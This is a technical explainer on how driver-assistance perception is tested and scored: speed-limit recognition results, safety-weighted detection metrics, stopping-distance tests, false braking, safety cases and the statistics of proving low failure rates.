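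| Car | Correct by distance | Correct at changes of limit | Average length of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% | About a third of a stretch |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% | About an eighth of a stretch |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% | About a sixth of a stretch |

The last column can be calculated from the other two if every error begins at a change of limit. A "stretch" is the average distance between changes.

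All three cars score above 90% when measured by distance. Yousif Al-Ani, who leads Thatcham's work on driver assistance, told Auto Express that the minimum should probably be 90% by event. Only the BMW would meet that minimum, by 0.3 percentage points.

Tests of three cars on British roads can show that the two scores differ widely, but not how the average new car performs. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reports Thatcham's claim that the three systems represent 10% of those in new cars. Neither magazine quotes a reply from the manufacturers or a regulator. Euro NCAP had earlier rated speed assistance as "adequate" in the MG and in the BMW 5 Series, which it grouped with the i5. That rating included a 60-mile road drive, and Euro NCAP is now introducing drives of about 1,200 miles in at least three countries.

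Counting events ignores the size of each error, so a limit misread by 10 mph counts the same as one misread by 40 mph. Al-Ani said that the Tesla's errors were usually 10 mph, while the BMW's were much larger. If the BMW's errors averaged 20 mph, they would add up to 194 mph over 100 changes of limit, compared with 174 mph for the Tesla. The BMW would then have the larger total error even though it read the most limits correctly.

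Counting only changes in the speed limit also misses errors made between those changes. If the camera reads a sign on an exit ramp while the car stays on the motorway, the limit has not changed, so there is no event to score. Counting by distance includes such errors, so testers could also report how many false changes a car shows per 100 km.

### Frames, people and average precision

Researchers usually score the detectors behind automatic emergency braking (AEB) on separate images, which creates a similar problem. Suppose 20 pedestrians each appear in 50 frames, and the detector misses 100 of these 1,000 appearances. Recall is 90% however the misses are distributed. If they are spread evenly, the detector misses each pedestrian in five frames, and a tracker can bridge the gaps. If they all fall on two pedestrians, the car never detects those two.

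Mean average precision adds further distortions because it ignores an object's distance and weights a miss by how many examples of that class the test set contains, not by the danger. If the set has equal numbers of cars and pedestrians, missing a pedestrian who is stepping into the road lowers the score about as much as missing a car parked 80 metres away on the far side.

The usual test of whether a box is in the right place also doesn't account for danger. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, give the example of two wrong boxes for a truck ahead, one too near and the other too far away by the same amount. Both overlap the truck equally and get the same score, but the far one may make the car brake too late.

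### Weighting errors by danger

One remedy is to give each missed object a weight. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, multiply two numbers between 0 and 1. The first, criticality, depends mainly on how soon the car would hit the object:

*C = 1 / (1 + e^(3(t − 2.5)))*

where *t* is the time to collision in seconds. At one second *C* is 0.99, at two and a half it is 0.5, and at four it is 0.01. Further rules cover near misses, vehicles behind the car, and pedestrians, who can change direction suddenly. The second number is the likely severity of the collision, which comes from accident data. For a pedestrian it depends on the car's speed and the person's age.

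The score then gives the worst miss 16 times the weight of an ordinary one, and the second worst four times the weight. Suppose a scene contains ten objects and the detector misses only a pedestrian with a criticality of 1 and a severity of 0.9. The other nine objects each have a criticality of 0.1. If the objects it found add nothing to the penalty, the safety score is 0.16 out of 1. If the only object it missed had no criticality, the safety score would be 1, although recall would be 90% in both cases.

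Gamerdinger and colleagues also score lane and object detection together, because an error in one can make an error in the other worse. Missing a car in the next lane matters little while the lane estimate is right, but if the estimated lane runs into the next one, the assisted car may steer towards the vehicle it missed.

A weighted score can change the gaps between results without changing their ranking. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) penalises missed objects only if they are relevant to a collision. In one of its comparisons, four results have precisions of 0.52, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.32, and safety scores of 0.58, 0.47, 0.19 and 0.13. Both measures rank the results in the same order, but the gap between the second and third is much larger in the safety score.

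Other researchers look at the path that the car plans. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) counts only visible objects that significantly affect the plan, and treats an object as missed if the detected box is too far behind the object's real surface. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) compares the path that the software plans from the true positions of all objects with the path it plans from the detector's output, and counts the difference as the detector's error. People without special training agreed with this measure significantly more often than with existing ones.

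*Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) argues that a change of plan does not always reflect how serious an error is. For example, a false detection on an empty road might move the planned path by a metre and endanger nobody, while a missed cyclist might move it by only 30 cm and cause a collision.

### Which scores predict collisions?

The case against average precision is weaker if cars whose detectors score higher also crash less. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) tested this with 16 laser-scanner detectors in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*. They ran each detector in the same simulated self-driving car on 36 routes through heavy traffic and counted the collisions. Liao and colleagues report a similar comparison from their own earlier simulations.

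| Score | Correlation with collisions (Schreier and colleagues) | Correlation with collisions (Liao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| nuScenes detection score | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Average precision weighted towards near objects | 0.96 | Not tested |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.77 | Not tested |
| nuScenes score combined with a safety measure | Not tested | 0.93 |

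The nuScenes score combines average precision with errors in an object's estimated position, size, direction and speed. Liao and colleagues' safety measure also checks whether the box covers the whole object as seen from the car and whether it places the object's near side too far away.

In Schreier and colleagues' test, ordinary average precision was a good guide, and weighting it by distance improved it only a little. With 16 detectors, some of that gain could be chance. Half of the detectors were copies saved halfway through training, so their quality varied widely, which tends to raise every correlation. The score based on the planned path did worst, although it is the most closely tied to driving. The researchers used only one planner, and another might react differently to the same errors.

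Liao and colleagues found a larger gap. Average precision accounted for about half of the variation in collisions, while their combined score accounted for about 86%. They designed that score themselves, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. Both studies simulated self-driving cars, in which no driver can correct a mistake.

Training results from Liao and colleagues give a better argument for weighting. When they trained an end-to-end driving network with a larger penalty for errors on the parts of objects nearest to the car, the share of planned paths that led to a collision fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, averaged over ten training runs. The network's nuScenes score, the usual detection measure, also fell, from 52.4% to 51.5%, so a team choosing between the two versions by that score would have picked the one with more collisions.

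Estimating how many crashes a better score would prevent is much less reliable. Liao and colleagues also estimate that roadside sensors could cut collisions between cars at an intersection from 5.48 to 2.67 a year. Their formula treats most of the random variation in yearly collision counts as if differences between detectors had caused it. They acknowledge that the estimate relies on strong assumptions.

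### How far away is far enough?

For AEB, a tester can ask a simpler question: did the detector find the obstacle while the car could still stop? The braking distance is

*d = v² / 2a*

where *v* is the speed in metres per second and *a* is the rate of braking. In the earlier example, a car at 100 km/h on a dry road needed 62 metres to stop, 48 of them for braking at 8 m/s² and 14 for recognising the obstacle and applying the brakes. On a wet road that allows only 5 m/s², braking takes about 77 metres, so the total is 91.

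Suppose a detector reliably finds a stopped car at 75 metres. The car carrying the detector stops with 13 metres to spare on a dry road, but hits the stopped car at about 46 km/h on a wet one. The detector performed equally well both times, so any score that ignores the road surface would be the same.

The detector will also perform worse in the wet, because it has to recognise the stopped car from farther away, where the car looks smaller and fainter. The car spans 29 pixels at 62 metres but only 20 at 91. If rain and spray reduce visibility to 200 metres, then by the earlier fog formula the car keeps 39% of its contrast at 62 metres and about 26% at 91.

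### Judging stop-sign detection by stopping distance

Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) turned this idea into a test in February 2026. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph. They calculated the stopping distance in metres as

*s·r / 3.6 + s² / (250·f)*

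where *s* is the speed in km/h, *r* the reaction time in seconds and *f* the grip of the road. With a reaction time of one second and a dry road, the result is about 26 metres.

Five detectors examined each frame, and the researchers averaged their confidence that a stop sign was present. The average had to reach 0.75 before the car came within 25.55 metres of the sign, and stay above 0.75 from then on. They ran 972 combinations of weather and obstacles, followed by 1,056 harsher ones. Many combinations passed, including a clear day with nothing in front of the sign. The paper describes these failures, among others:

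| Scene | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which it rose above 0.75 for good |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather, ambulance hides part of the sign | About 0 | About 13 m |
| Clear day, altered sign | 0.40 | About 8 m |
| Altered sign, sun straight ahead | 0.40 | About 8 m |
| Altered sign, thick fog, low sun | 0.02 | 11 to 12 m |

A car travelling at 30 mph needs about 12 metres to brake to a stop on a dry road, not counting reaction time. A car that waited until it was 8 metres from the sign would run past it even if it then braked instantly. The detectors' average performance over all frames could still look respectable, because they do well close to the sign, when the car can no longer stop in time.

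The altered sign had different colours, contrast and texture. It caused about the same loss of confidence on a clear day as with the sun ahead, so these two scenes don't show that glare made the sign harder to detect. The glare scene is also a doubtful test of low sun, because its settings put the sun ten degrees below the horizon. The evidence on fog is better. For one of the five detectors, the researchers compared three fog densities at each of four degrees of obstruction, and in all four cases confidence fell as the fog thickened.

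The test applies the dry-road limit of 25.55 metres even in simulated downpours, although the paper calculates a stopping distance of 51 metres for a wet road. The 51-metre figure assumes a very slippery road, with a grip of 0.25. A grip of 0.5, which allows braking at close to the 5 m/s² used above, would give about 32 metres. Some rainy scenes that passed might therefore have failed under a wet-road limit.

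In other ways the test is stricter than a real car would need. If three detectors report a confidence of 0.9 and two detect nothing, the average is 0.54 and the frame fails, even though most of the detectors found the sign. The test also gives no credit for earlier detections. In one of two drives with a real car, a person stood partly in front of the sign as the car approached at 10 mph or less. Confidence was high from 28 metres to about 12, fell to 0.15 at 10 metres, and recovered at 7 metres, just before the stopping distance of 6 metres. The researchers class this as unsafe, but most of the cars that Wang and colleagues tested would probably have kept the earlier detection in memory.

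In the other drive, at 25 mph, memory would not have helped because all five detectors missed the sign until the car was inside the stopping distance of 19 metres. Average confidence reached 0.75 only at about 13 metres. A person was driving both times, so nobody was at risk from the detectors. The simulated pictures are less realistic than photographs. They also lack motion blur, which could make real detection worse at higher speeds.

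### The cost of braking for nothing

A test of stopping distance also has to check for false positives, as the US braking standard does, and the unit matters here too. Suppose a car brakes hard for no reason once every 50,000 km. At an average of 50 km/h and ten frames a second, that is one bad decision in 36 million frames, which looks perfect. But a million such cars, each driving 15,000 km a year, would make 300,000 false stops a year.

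A count of false activations gives each one the same weight, although the danger depends on the traffic behind and on how long the braking lasts. For example, a driver might be following one second behind at 100 km/h and need one and a half seconds to react. If the car in front brakes at 8 m/s² for one second and then releases the brakes, the follower can match its speed with about 16 metres to spare. If the car in front keeps braking, the follower hits it about three seconds after the braking began, at a speed difference of 43 km/h, even with equally good brakes.

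Evidence from the road seldom gives a usable rate. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla cars after receiving 354 complaints of unexpected braking over nine months. If each car drove 10,000 km in that time, there was about one complaint per 12 million km. The true rate of false braking is probably much higher, because most drivers don't report a brief scare to the regulator.

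Speed-sign errors can also cause false braking if ISA controls the cruise control. Thatcham's three cars repeatedly displayed limits that do not exist in Britain, such as 5, 15 and 100 mph. FleetPoint's *Thatcham Research Calls for ISA Testing Reform* reports Thatcham's warning that such readings could make a car brake or accelerate unexpectedly. The risk is plausible, but Thatcham doesn't say how often this happened. Al-Ani proposes filtering out limits the country doesn't use, the simplest of the plausibility checks described earlier.

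Auto Express compared seven more cars in November 2026. According to BMWBLOG's *The BMW iX3 Beat Tesla And Volvo* (2026), the BMW iX3 missed no speed limit and never beeped without a reason. The Jaecoo 7 gave false lane and distraction warnings, and showed different speed limits on its two displays. Autoblog.nl's *Eigenlijk iedere auto verslaat Tesla met semi-zelfrijdende functies* adds that the Jaecoo and the Leapmotor B10 both intervened several times when nothing was wrong, but doesn't specify whether they braked or steered. Jaecoo has promised a free software update from early 2027, and Leapmotor says a recent update made more than ten improvements to the B10. The magazine's testers awarded points, which can't be converted into errors per kilometre.

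Safety-weighted scores can make this problem worse. Gamerdinger and colleagues' formula for objects ignores detections of objects that are not there. Liao and colleagues' safety measure tolerates boxes that are too large or too near, and relies on the nuScenes score to penalise false positives. But a box half a metre too wide can make a car in the next lane seem to block the road. In Schreier and colleagues' simulator, weighting average precision by distance made it a better predictor of collisions but a worse predictor of the overall driving score, which also rewards a car for completing its route. They attribute this to the weighting favouring defensive cars, which don't get as far.

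UL 4600 is a voluntary American safety standard for autonomous products. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021), the standard requires a manufacturer that claims acceptable perception to support the claim with at least the false negative rate and the false positive rate. It does not specify how to test them.

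Somebody still has to decide how many false stops are acceptable to prevent one crash. Suppose a million kilometres of driving contain ten real emergencies. With a high threshold, AEB misses 2% of them and brakes unnecessarily ten times. With a low threshold, it misses 1% and brakes unnecessarily 50 times. The low threshold avoids an average of 0.1 missed emergencies but causes 40 more false stops. It is safer only if a missed emergency does, on average, more than 400 times as much harm as a false stop.

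## What a finite set of tests can prove about safety

Once a manufacturer has decided what to count and how many failures to accept, it has to show that its cars will stay below that number on roads where nobody tested them. Engineers set out the reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The test results in a safety case are usually much easier to check than the steps that lead from them to the safety claim.

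### The parts of a safety case

A safety case for a camera that has to find stopped cars might contain the following:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Missed stopped cars cause less than one collision in ten million kilometres |
| Context | Motorways and country roads at up to 100 km/h, by day and night, with a driver who stays responsible |
| Sub-claims | The detector finds stopped cars early enough in clear air, rain and low sun; the test pictures resemble these roads; the list of conditions omits nothing important |
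| Evidence | Detection rates, weather statistics, simulations and reviews of the list |

The context limits the claim. If the context leaves out fog, the safety case does not cover a driver who uses the function in fog. The sub-claims must also together be enough to establish the main claim. Excellent detection rates are not enough if nobody has worked out how a missed detection affects the car.

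Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, found this gap in earlier safety cases. In one template, the example claim for the whole car was at most 89 crashes per million miles. The example claim for the detector was that it correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. Nothing in the template connected the two figures. The researchers propose to connect them with a calculation:

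*crash rate ≤ R + the sum of (exposure × chance of the errors × chance of a crash)*

The sum covers every dangerous pattern of errors that engineers have listed, such as losing track of a stopped car. Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where that pattern matters, and *R* covers the patterns missing from the list. Engineers can treat the total as a risk budget and divide it among the patterns. They can also split the chance of the errors by condition, such as rain or poor light. These steps are all arithmetic, so any guesswork must be in the underlying evidence.

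### Fourteen missed frames

Salay and colleagues analyzed the stopped-car scenario that Salvi and colleagues later used. In it, the system loses track of the car after nine missed frames in a row, and five more lead to a crash.

Suppose the detector misses each frame with probability 0.1, independently of the others. It then misses all of 14 given frames with probability 0.1¹⁴, or 10⁻¹⁴. A car that met a stopped vehicle every 500 metres would drive about 50 trillion kilometres, on average, before the detector missed all 14 frames.

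Now suppose that in one approach out of 10,000, glare from low sun hides the stopped car for a second and a half. At ten frames a second, the detector misses all 14 frames for the same reason. The probability of a crash is then about 10⁻⁴, the same as the probability of the glare and ten billion times higher than before. Even if the detector found the car in one frame out of ten during the glare, it would miss 14 in a row 23% of the time.

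Halving the ordinary miss rate to 0.05 would make 14 independent misses about 16,000 times less likely, but the total probability would stay at about 10⁻⁴. Making the glare half as frequent would halve the total. The glare raises the average miss rate only from 10% to 10.01%. A claim about collisions can therefore depend almost entirely on a condition that barely affects the detector's average score, which is the main reason to test worst cases separately.

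Salay and colleagues used real test data for their own calculation. The detector worked with a laser scanner instead of a camera, in an automated car that drove at up to 40 km/h and never braked harder than 2.86 m/s². A car with stronger brakes could survive more misses. The researchers counted any 14 misses during an approach of up to 55 frames, whether or not they came in a row, and treated all of these cases as crashes. They calculated separate figures for crowded scenes, which they expected to be harder:

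| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit at 99% confidence | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Chance of at least 14 misses at that limit | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 490 |

Combined, these give at most one crash in about 10,000 approaches. The researchers assumed one approach every 500 metres, so the limit is one crash every 5,000 km, which is far too often for a car on sale. Crowded scenes account for 89% of that limit because few crowded frames were tested, even though the detector did slightly better in them. If the researchers had tested 1,479 crowded frames and measured the same 4.5%, the figure for crowded scenes would have been roughly 800 times lower.

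The calculation uses a cautious estimate of the miss rate but treats the misses as independent. The researchers acknowledge that this is wrong for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it. A lorry on its side, for example, could go undetected for the whole approach.

Salvi and colleagues repeated the exercise with a camera and avoided the assumption by counting every dangerous miss in a single frame as a crash. Their upper limit on the crash rate is about one every 2 km. The true rate must be far lower, since the tracker compensates for a single missed frame, but a limit this loose cannot support a claim of safety. Salvi and colleagues leave it to a safety expert to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

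### From accepted crashes to a pass mark

In an example acceptance criterion from ISO 21448, an automatic emergency braking (AEB) system may brake without reason no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), a study funded by the car supplier Continental, works through this example. If a country's cars drive 600 billion km a year and have 120,000 such collisions, the limit is one false braking event per 5 million km.

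This comparison is strict because many false braking events end without a collision, but it is also lenient because AEB prevents only some of the rear-end collisions that people cause. The manufacturer can make the limit stricter by adding a safety factor.

The detector needs its own criterion. Engineers can write it as a contract that requires the detector to reach a stated performance as long as stated assumptions hold. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) describes this approach for pedestrian detection. The assumptions might be that the camera delivers a sharp picture and that later software compares the detections with radar. The guarantee has to specify the distance from which the detector must detect pedestrians, and whether a cyclist or a person half hidden by a parked car counts.

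The guarantee can be less strict if radar finds most of the pedestrians that the camera misses. The criterion might also require the detector to be confident and correct on 95% of its inputs, with the remaining errors spread equally over all scenarios. A detector that reached 95% but made all its errors at night would then fail.

Reliability requirements can also be based on human eyesight. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* cites earlier work that did this using image changes that don't affect how well people see. For example, a network would have to cope with any blur that doesn't reduce people's performance. This sets a limit for worst-case searches that doesn't depend on the tester's judgment. But the requirement is weak in low sun, when people also see badly and most need help.

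### SMIRK, a safety case that anyone can read

Manufacturers rarely publish their safety cases. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published a complete one for the neural network in SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system that runs in a simulator. They followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York that divides the work into six stages and produces 34 documents and other pieces of evidence:

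1. **Scope.** SMIRK must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking for a "ghost".
2. **Requirements.** The network may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, for example, and must place each one to within 50 cm.
3. **Data.** The simulator produced 4,928 scenes with eight human figures, who walked or ran at different speeds, angles and distances.
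4. **Training.** The developers trained the network on three of the figures and checked it on two others.
5. **Verification.** A separate test used the last three figures, a woman in business clothes, a child and a road worker.
6. **Deployment.** The team connected the network to the rest of the system and tested the whole.

Each of the six stages ends with an argument, and together these arguments form the safety case. Putting all pictures of a given figure in either the training set or the test set is stricter than dividing the pictures at random, because the network cannot pass by memorizing a particular figure's clothes.

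Borg and colleagues conclude that they have enough evidence for the network within its operating domain. That domain is limited to single-lane country roads in clear daylight with the sun overhead, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even for this small domain, the safety case became large, and the researchers insist that nobody should use SMIRK in a real car. Most of the conditions that make a camera fail lie outside the domain, so the safety case doesn't cover them.

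The pass marks are also only loosely tied to accidents. The SMIRK team took the requirement of 93% accuracy within 80 metres from an example in the AMLAS guidance, then checked that it suited their system. They did not derive it from an accepted number of collisions, so it lacks the connection that Salay and colleagues ask for.

One requirement addresses bursts of misses. In at least 99% of five-frame sequences, the network must miss a pedestrian in no more than one frame. A network that missed 7% of frames independently would break this rule, because 4.2% of its sequences would contain two or more misses. It would have to lower its miss rate to about 3.3% to comply. If its misses came in long bursts, it could miss only about 1% of frames. But the rule doesn't limit the number of misses in the remaining 1% of sequences, which could include a long run of misses during glare.

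The evidence on false detections is weaker. The team represented objects that are not pedestrians with spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders, whereas real roads have dogs, bins and advertising figures. They acknowledge that using simulated data limits the value of these examples. The network may report a false pedestrian in 0.1% of images, which would mean one every 100 seconds if it ran continuously at ten frames a second. SMIRK therefore relies on a radar, which must first detect an object on a collision course, and on a monitor that rejects unfamiliar images.

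Other teams have adopted this kind of argument. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes a safety case built from similar templates for an automated parking system's object detector, and calculates how much confidence the evidence justifies.

### What a test without failures proves

Suppose a system fails in a share *p* of trials. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* of them is

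*(1 − p)ⁿ*

If a system fails each independent trial with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. After *n* trials without a failure, a tester can therefore rule out failure rates above about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Three hundred failure-free trials rule out rates above about 1%, and three million rule out rates above about one in a million.

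The 95% means that a system exactly at the limit would pass by luck in one test out of 20. It is not the chance that a system that passed is good enough, which also depends on how likely the system was to be good enough before the test.

Betschinske and colleagues give the same rule for distance:

*distance without a failure = −ln(α) / A*

Here *A* is the accepted number of failures per kilometre, and *α* is the chance that a system at the limit passes by luck. If the manufacturer accepts one false braking event per 5 million km, as in the earlier example, it has to drive these distances without one:

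| Confidence | Chance that a system at the limit passes | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 33% | 5.5 million km |
| 90% | 10% | 11.5 million km |
| 95% | 5% | 15 million km |
| 99% | 1% | 23 million km |

The example in ISO 21448 uses a 67% confidence level, but the standard does not require any particular level. So two manufacturers could accept the same failure rate, yet one could drive about four times as far as the other to demonstrate it.

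Good systems also often fail the test. A car that brakes falsely half as often as the limit allows has a 22% chance of completing the 95% test without a failure. A car ten times better than the limit has a 74% chance. A manufacturer can raise these chances by allowing one failure, but the test then needs about 24 million km instead of 15 million, and the manufacturer has to choose the rule before the test starts.

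If a team plans a test that allows no failures, sees one, and then extends the drive to 24 million km, it gives a bad system a second chance to pass. A system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would pass 7.6% of the time this way, instead of 5%. Betschinske and colleagues explain that the team must start again after a failed test, and must change the system first if the failure is serious.

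Splitting the claim into parts can make testing much shorter. In the winter-sun example, the manufacturer accepted 0.1 harmful events per million km from signs in low sun. Proving this by ordinary driving takes 30 million km without an event. Under the earlier estimates, the camera stays within this limit if it misses at most 4% of the signs it encounters in low sun. Showing that takes 74 independent signs read without a miss.

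The two tests provide more similar evidence than their lengths suggest. On the same estimates, a car driven 30 million km would meet about 75 critical signs, meaning signs in low sun where the map is wrong and the driver overlooks the limit. The rest of the drive adds no evidence about low sun. But the short test assumes that the frequencies of low sun, wrong maps and inattentive drivers are known, whereas the long drive would include them at their real frequencies. If the manufacturer estimates two such factors separately, each with 95% confidence, it can count on only 90% confidence in the combined result.

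A good record from an earlier car could also shorten the test. Bayesian statistics combine an initial belief about the failure rate with the new results, and the earlier record could inform that belief. But Betschinske and colleagues warn that even a small change to the system can alter its behaviour considerably, and that no standard method exists for turning old records into an initial belief. They recommend starting without one, which leaves the required distance unchanged.

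### Why a thousand frames are not a thousand trials

The rule of three, which gives an upper limit of 3/*n* on the error rate, assumes that trials are independent. Video frames are not, because neighbouring frames show the same sign from almost the same place in the same light. Suppose a car passes 1,000 signs, sees each one in 30 frames and reads all 30,000 frames correctly. Treating the frames as independent would give a limit of one error in 10,000. Counting each sign as one trial gives a limit of one in 333, which is 30 times weaker.

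Even the signs may not be independent. If the car drove past all of them on one sunny afternoon, the test covered only one kind of weather, and another 10,000 signs that afternoon would not show how well the detector works in fog. Tests on recorded pictures have an extreme version of this problem. A network with fixed weights normally gives the same answer each time it sees the same picture, so running one picture a million times counts as one trial.

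A manufacturer also needs enough independent trials in every condition that its safety claim covers, unless it has evidence that a detector that meets its target in one condition also meets it in the others. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which deals with laser-scanner detectors, notes that none of the earlier work it reviews examines whether this is true.

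### Weighting hard tests by how often they occur

Deliberately hard tests overstate the failure rate on the road, but testers can correct for this if they know how common each condition is. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 signs, half of them in low sun, the results might be:

| Light | Share of signs on the road | Signs tested | Missed | Weight of each test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | 1% | 500 | 100 | 0.02 |
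| Other | 99% | 500 | 1 | 1.98 |

The raw miss rate is 10.1%. To correct it, the tester weights each miss by its condition's share on the road divided by that condition's share in the test. The 100 misses in low sun then count as 2, and the single miss in other light counts as 1.98. The estimated miss rate on the road is 3.98 out of 1,000, or 0.4%.

Statisticians call this importance sampling. It produces many failures from few tests, which gives a precise estimate for the hard condition. But the one miss in ordinary light affects the result as much as all 100 in low sun, and there could easily have been none or three by chance. The estimate also depends on the assumed frequencies. If 3% of signs stand in low sun, the estimated miss rate doubles to 0.8%. Weighting also can't correct for a condition the testers left out.

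Testing in the worst conditions saves fewer trials than it first appears to. Suppose a manufacturer accepts one missed car in a million approaches, and one approach in 10,000 is through thick fog. To keep the misses in fog within that limit, the detector has to miss fewer than 1% of cars there, and showing this takes 300 independent tests without a miss. But those tests don't measure how the detector performs on the other 9,999 approaches in 10,000. Proving by testing alone that it also stays within one miss in a million on those approaches still takes about three million trials.

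Researchers often use importance sampling in simulators, where they control every setting. Betschinske and colleagues found no study that applied it to test drives on real roads. Routes differ in their bends, traffic, weather and much else, and nobody has a reliable way to describe how often each combination occurs.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Another way to estimate rare failures is to study the events that almost became failures. Extreme-value methods fit a curve to the worst results in a test and extend it to results that are worse still. For the stopped car, a tester could record the longest time for which the detector lost sight of the car in each approach. The usual formula for times above a threshold *u* is

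*P(longer than t) = P(longer than u) × (1 + ξ(t − u)/s)^(−1/ξ)*

The scale *s* describes how quickly long losses become rarer, and the shape *ξ* describes how heavy the curve's tail is. When *ξ* is close to zero, the last factor is approximately *e^(−(t−u)/s)*.

Suppose that in 50 of 5,000 approaches, the detector loses the car for more than 0.4 seconds, and that *s* is 0.1 seconds. A loss of 1.4 seconds, or 14 frames, leads to a crash. If *ξ* is zero, a loss that long happens about once in 2.2 million approaches. If *ξ* is 0.3, it happens about once in 10,000. With only 50 long losses to analyze, the tester may be unable to tell which value is right.

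The method also assumes that long losses arise in the same way as shorter ones. If short losses come from flickering scores and long ones from glare, a curve fitted to data from cloudy days will not predict the long losses. Near misses are most useful when the test includes the condition that causes the worst losses.

Betschinske and colleagues list extreme-value analysis and importance sampling among the possible ways to reduce road testing. They conclude that every method they examined has missing steps or other substantial weaknesses, and that none can fully replace driving on real roads.

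### Using the structure of the network

The tests described so far use only the network's inputs and outputs. In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues at the University of Bremen (2023) propose analysing the trained network's layers mathematically to divide all possible input pictures into classes. Statistical tests based on these classes then estimate the remaining probability of an error, with an upper confidence limit.

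Sorting pictures into classes is meant to show that the tests have exercised the whole network. A thousand ordinary pictures might all use similar parts of it, and tracking their classes would reveal this. But the tester needs the network's weights, which suppliers rarely share. The estimate still depends on how often pictures from each class occur in real traffic.

The researchers developed the method for driverless freight trains, which need cameras to spot obstacles on the track. They calculate that a suitable design could keep the rate of dangerous failures below 10⁻⁷ per hour at speeds of up to 120 km/h, even with cameras alone. Checking this by testing the complete train would take 30 million hours without a failure, or about 3,400 years, so they calculate the rate from the error rates of the parts. The design has three subsystems with two channels each, and the track counts as clear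 only if all three subsystems agree.

The result does not transfer easily to cars. Peleska and colleagues assume that the channels fail independently, which is hard to achieve for networks that share a sensor, as the earlier experiments with handwritten characters showed. A train can also stop safely when its subsystems disagree, whereas a car that braked hard at every disagreement would endanger the traffic behind it.

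### Conditions that nobody listed

All these calculations cover only the conditions that somebody thought of or happened to meet during the test. Salay and colleagues include the rest in their formula as *R*, but they don't give *R* a value in their example. They suggest that engineers could base it on a US list of pre-crash situations that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. The remaining 0.6% would be a starting point for *R*.

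That figure comes from crashes with human drivers. A camera can fail in ways that people do not, such as by reading a speed limit from a sticker on a lorry, and no crash record would contain such a failure. The list also describes what the vehicles were doing, such as approaching a stopped car, but not every reflection or shadow that might hide the car.

**Coverage measures** show how much of a list the tests have covered. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) proposes a procedure for driving systems. Testers divide the data into groups relevant to safety, chosen in advance, and report the evidence for each. The procedure also helps them choose which samples to examine when they can't examine them all. The report would show if a manufacturer had tested 10,000 signs in daylight but only 12 in low sun. But the procedure doesn't include a search for new groups, so even a complete report can omit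 a condition that matters for safety.

Engineers can get some idea of how much their recordings have missed from the Good–Turing estimate, which uses the number of types seen exactly once. Suppose they record 10,000 unusual scenes, sort them into types, and find 50 types that occurred only once. The chance that the next unusual scene belongs to a new type is then about 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%. They can use this figure to decide whether to keep collecting scenes, but not to predict whether a new type will be dangerous. The estimate also applies only to the kind of roads and weather where they recorded the scenes.

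**Staged release** uses the first customers' cars to extend the test. A manufacturer could sell only 10,000 cars at first, or enable the function only on motorways, and expand later if nothing goes wrong. If each of the 10,000 cars drives 15,000 km a year, the fleet covers 150 million km in a year. A year without failures would rule out rates above one in 50 million km, but at that rate a million cars could still have 300 failures a year. Cars released in April will not be driven in low winter sun for months, and a software update before then weakens the evidence from the first months. The early drivers and the people around them also bear the risk of the test.

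**Field monitoring** continues after the full release. ISO 21448 requires the manufacturer to monitor cars in use and check whether its estimate of the remaining risk was accurate. This is the only one of the three measures that covers every road where customers drive, but it depends on the manufacturer noticing failures. If the cars record only one failure in ten, 150 million km without a recorded failure rules out only rates above one in 5 million km.

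Cars can record some failures automatically. If the driver brakes hard but the system has detected nothing ahead, the car can save the pictures for engineers to examine. This doesn't work if the driver also overlooks the hazard, or sees it early and slows down gently.

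## Do warnings and attentive drivers cover what the camera misses?

A driver who slows gently for a hazard the camera missed may have prevented a crash, but leaves no record of it. Many safety claims for assistance systems depend on such drivers. In the winter-sun example, the manufacturer assumed that drivers would overlook only one wrong speed limit in ten, and this estimate alone allowed the camera to miss ten times as many signs as it otherwise could have.

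The claims usually assume that when the camera fails, the system detects the failure and warns the driver, who then acts in time. If each of these three steps succeeds in 90% of the cases that reach it, all three succeed in only about 73% of cases. An alert driver can also act without a warning, but then safety depends on the driver's attention alone.

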